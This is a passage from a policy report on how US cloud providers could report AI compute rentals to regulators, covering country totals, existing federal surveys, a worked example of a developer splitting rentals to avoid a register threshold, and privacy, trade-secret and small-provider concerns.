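The totals by country are the best place to start, because they require no customer names and would replace the very uncertain estimates of Chinese rentals. Providers would have to trace their large customers to an ultimate parent company, but a register would require the same work.

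Only the register would let a regulator add up one customer's use across several providers. It would also show if a little-known company suddenly became one of the country's largest compute users.

A notice of a training run should come from the developer, because the provider often doesn't know exactly what its customer plans to train. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring notice before a frontier training run, along with reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. The government could encourage compliance by making access to the newest chips depend on taking part. The threshold for notice would have to be below 10²⁶ operations, or the notices would miss most models like Anthropic's 2026 releases.

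In banking, suspicious activity reports lead to far more investigations than cash reports do, which is a reason to include them in a compute reporting scheme. The criteria for filing one would have to be concrete, or providers would apply them very differently. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives the example of a biological research laboratory using an unusually large amount of compute. Other good triggers would be a false statement about ownership or a reservation of 5,000 chips by a customer with no visible business.

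Published statistics would help researchers, journalists and Congress, who would not see the confidential reports. A yearly table could show how much compute US providers rent to customers from each country. If ByteDance accounted for nearly all of the Chinese total in one region, the agency could combine that region with another to avoid revealing the company's usage.

### Surveys the government already runs

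The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a statistical agency in the Commerce Department, already collects data similar to the totals by country. Companies with large sales of services abroad must report those sales every quarter by type of service, including cloud computing, and by the customer's country. BEA can use the data only for statistics and analysis, and it does not publish any figure that would reveal one company's business.

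BEA's survey measures dollars, so using it to estimate chips has all the problems of converting revenue into chips. It also counts customers by where they are located. If ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary rents chips from a US provider, that counts as a sale to Singapore, and a rental to its US subsidiary isn't counted as an export. Asking about chip-hours and the customer's ultimate parent would fix most of this for cross-border sales. To cover sales by US providers' foreign subsidiaries, such as one that rents out chips in Malaysia, BEA would need to add the same questions to its separate surveys of multinational companies.

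The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, is building a survey of data centres. In March 2026 it launched voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area, where it had identified 196 companies that run data centres (EIA, 2026). The questions covered electricity use, energy sources, the site and its servers. EIA's administrator described the pilots as a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey.

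On 27 November, EIA proposed a yearly survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 filers, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). One megawatt can power at most about 690 H100s, close to the 758 at which BIS's rule on remote access applies. The survey would reach quite small AI clusters, but it would measure whole buildings. A cloud provider's data centre might have hundreds of customers, and its electricity use doesn't show how much compute each one rents.

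Energy regulators have also approved a register of large loads, to which utilities will have to report customers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Fifty megawatts can power about 34,000 H100s. The utility's customer is normally whoever runs the data centre, so an AI developer that rents the chips would not appear on the register. But the arrangement is very close to a compute register, because a supplier reports its biggest customers so that the government can plan for them.

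Because the agency running a statistical survey can't pass the answers to investigators, companies have less reason to fear answering honestly, but BIS also couldn't use BEA's data to find an unlicensed Chinese customer. A survey would suit the totals by country and the published statistics, but a register meant for enforcement would need its own legal basis, with an exception to the Stored Communications Act.

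### One customer with three providers

Suppose a register covers any customer that uses more than 10 million H100-hours at one provider in a quarter. That much compute costs $20 million and is equivalent to running about 4,500 chips continuously for the quarter.

Sorrel, an invented AI developer, wants to stay off the register. It rents 4,000 H100s from Northgate, the US provider in the earlier examples, and 4,000 from each of two others, Calder and Eastmoor. It signs Northgate's contract in its own name, Calder's through a subsidiary in Singapore, and Eastmoor's through a new company called Fen Analytics. In a quarter of 2,208 hours, each provider supplies

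$$4{,}000 \times 2{,}208 \approx 8.8\ \text{million H100-hours},$$

which is 88% of the threshold. Sorrel's total is 26.5 million. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, that is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than $50 million of H100 time would provide.

With a shared customer identifier, all providers would use the same code for customers with the same ultimate parent. The identifier alone would not reveal Sorrel, because no provider would have anything to report. Providers would also have to report customers well below the level that interests the regulator. The table compares the threshold of 10 million H100-hours with a much lower one of 1 million, or about 450 chips.

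| Providers report customers above | Without a shared identifier | With a shared identifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million H100-hours | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 million H100-hours | Three medium-sized customers with 8.8 million hours each | One large customer with 26.5 million hours |

To stay below the lower threshold, Sorrel would have to split the same work among 27 providers, which would make training a large model very hard.

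The lower threshold would produce a manageable number of reports. Even if customers of exactly the minimum size had rented all roughly 9 million H100-equivalents in King's upper bound, providers would have filed about 20,000 reports a quarter, or 80,000 a year. That is less than 0.4% of the number of cash reports FinCEN receives. Most of the chips are probably in much larger rentals, so the real number would be far lower, and a small team could read every report.

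The identifier works only if each provider finds the right parent. If Eastmoor doesn't discover that Sorrel owns Fen Analytics, the regulator will see two seemingly unrelated customers, one with 17.7 million hours and the other with 8.8 million. A compute register could adopt the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code already used in financial markets. Providers then wouldn't have to invent a new code, but someone would still have to check who owns Fen Analytics.

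Sorrel could also stay below the higher threshold by spreading a rental across two quarters. If it rented 8,000 H100s from Northgate for 92 days, starting halfway through a quarter, it would use 8.8 million hours in each quarter. A rolling 90-day total would catch this. Bank customers did the same when they split cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 limit, which is called structuring. The Treasury responded in 1987 by making banks add up related transactions, and structuring is now a crime.

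Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to find customers like Sorrel. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. But Northgate would still learn that Sorrel also buys from Calder, which would be useful when it next negotiates a price. Egan and Heim also warn that antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, and want the government to publish guidance. Both problems are smaller if each provider reports only to the regulator, which then adds up each customer's compute.

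Banks' experience also favours a central register. Banks may share information about suspected money laundering with each other, but they don't have to. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so, but only 1.4% of suspicious activity reports in 2025, about 65,000, mentioned such sharing.

FinCEN's compulsory searches produce more. In 2025 it sent 1,065 requests from investigators to nearly 14,000 financial institutions, asking whether they had dealt with any of 6,883 suspects. It received 64,259 positive answers, an average of more than nine per suspect. BIS could ask cloud providers about Sorrel in the same way, without a standing register, but it would first need a reason to suspect Sorrel.

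### Is it surveillance?

Egan and Heim's scheme does involve a trade-off with privacy, although they argue that it needs none because providers already have the usage data. A company may be content for Northgate to know how many chips it rents and still object to Northgate telling the government. The scheme would also go well beyond chip counts by collecting owners' home addresses and considering where a customer's internet traffic comes from.

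*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the think tank ITIF's view that know-your-customer rules for the cloud are incompatible with privacy rules. That is largely right for automatic reports of customers' names under current US law. But Congress could resolve the conflict with a narrow exception, and a record of a company's chip-hours contains very little personal information.

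The effect on privacy depends more on what the government monitors than on whether it collects data at all. *Beyond Training* points out that checking individual requests to a finished model intrudes on its users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. A register of chip-hours would show that a chatbot company rented 20,000 chips, but not what anyone asked the chatbot.

Limiting the scheme to large users would keep almost everyone else out of the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines large-scale use as the amount of computation thousands of advanced chips can do over several months, and notes that leaving out smaller users limits the potential for government overreach. No private individual is likely to rent 450 H100s for a quarter, and a student who rents eight would not be registered.

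The more serious worry is that the scheme would grow, as bank reporting has. Inflation has cut the real value of the $10,000 threshold by about 86% since 1972, while new laws and rules have extended reporting to more kinds of institution and added fields to the form. 464 agencies can now search FinCEN's database directly. A compute law could guard against this growth by tying the threshold to the supply of chips, listing the permitted fields, and naming the few agencies with access. It could also leave owners' home addresses and identity documents with the provider, where investigators could subpoena them.

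### Trade secrets

A developer's computing power reveals a lot about its plans. A rival that learned a developer had doubled its chips in one quarter could guess that a large training run was coming. A regulator's database would hold this information for every major developer, making it a very attractive target for hackers and foreign intelligence services.

Some of this information is already public. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, and CoreWeave announces its largest contracts. But companies choose what to announce and when, and many of CoreWeave's customers are not publicly known.

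The objection is strongest against advance notices of training runs and quite weak against totals by country. A register could reduce the harm by covering the previous quarter and leaving out the purpose of each rental. BIS already holds similar secrets in export licence applications. The register would still need better security than an ordinary government web form, because one leak would expose the whole industry's secrets.

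### Small providers

Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a few customers of a few large, well-funded providers. That was reasonable in 2023, but smaller cloud companies have since become important suppliers of AI compute. Compliance staff would take up a larger share of the budget at a company with 40 employees than at Microsoft.

A minimum size for customers works better than an exemption for small providers, because customers like Sorrel would go to the exempt providers. A provider with 5,000 H100s can have at most 11 customers that use 1 million H100-hours in a quarter. At $2 an hour, a customer using that much every quarter would pay about $8 million a year. If a thorough ownership check cost $5,000, that would be less than 0.1% of the customer's annual payments. A provider with no customers above the minimum would only have to confirm this once a quarter.

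Resellers are harder to deal with, because a reseller with very few staff may be the only company that knows who uses the chips. It could report to the regulator directly, or give its customers' details to the provider to pass on, as Commerce's 2024 draft would have required of foreign resellers for large training runs. If it did neither, the provider should report the reseller as a large customer with unknown end users, so that the regulator would at least know which company to ask.
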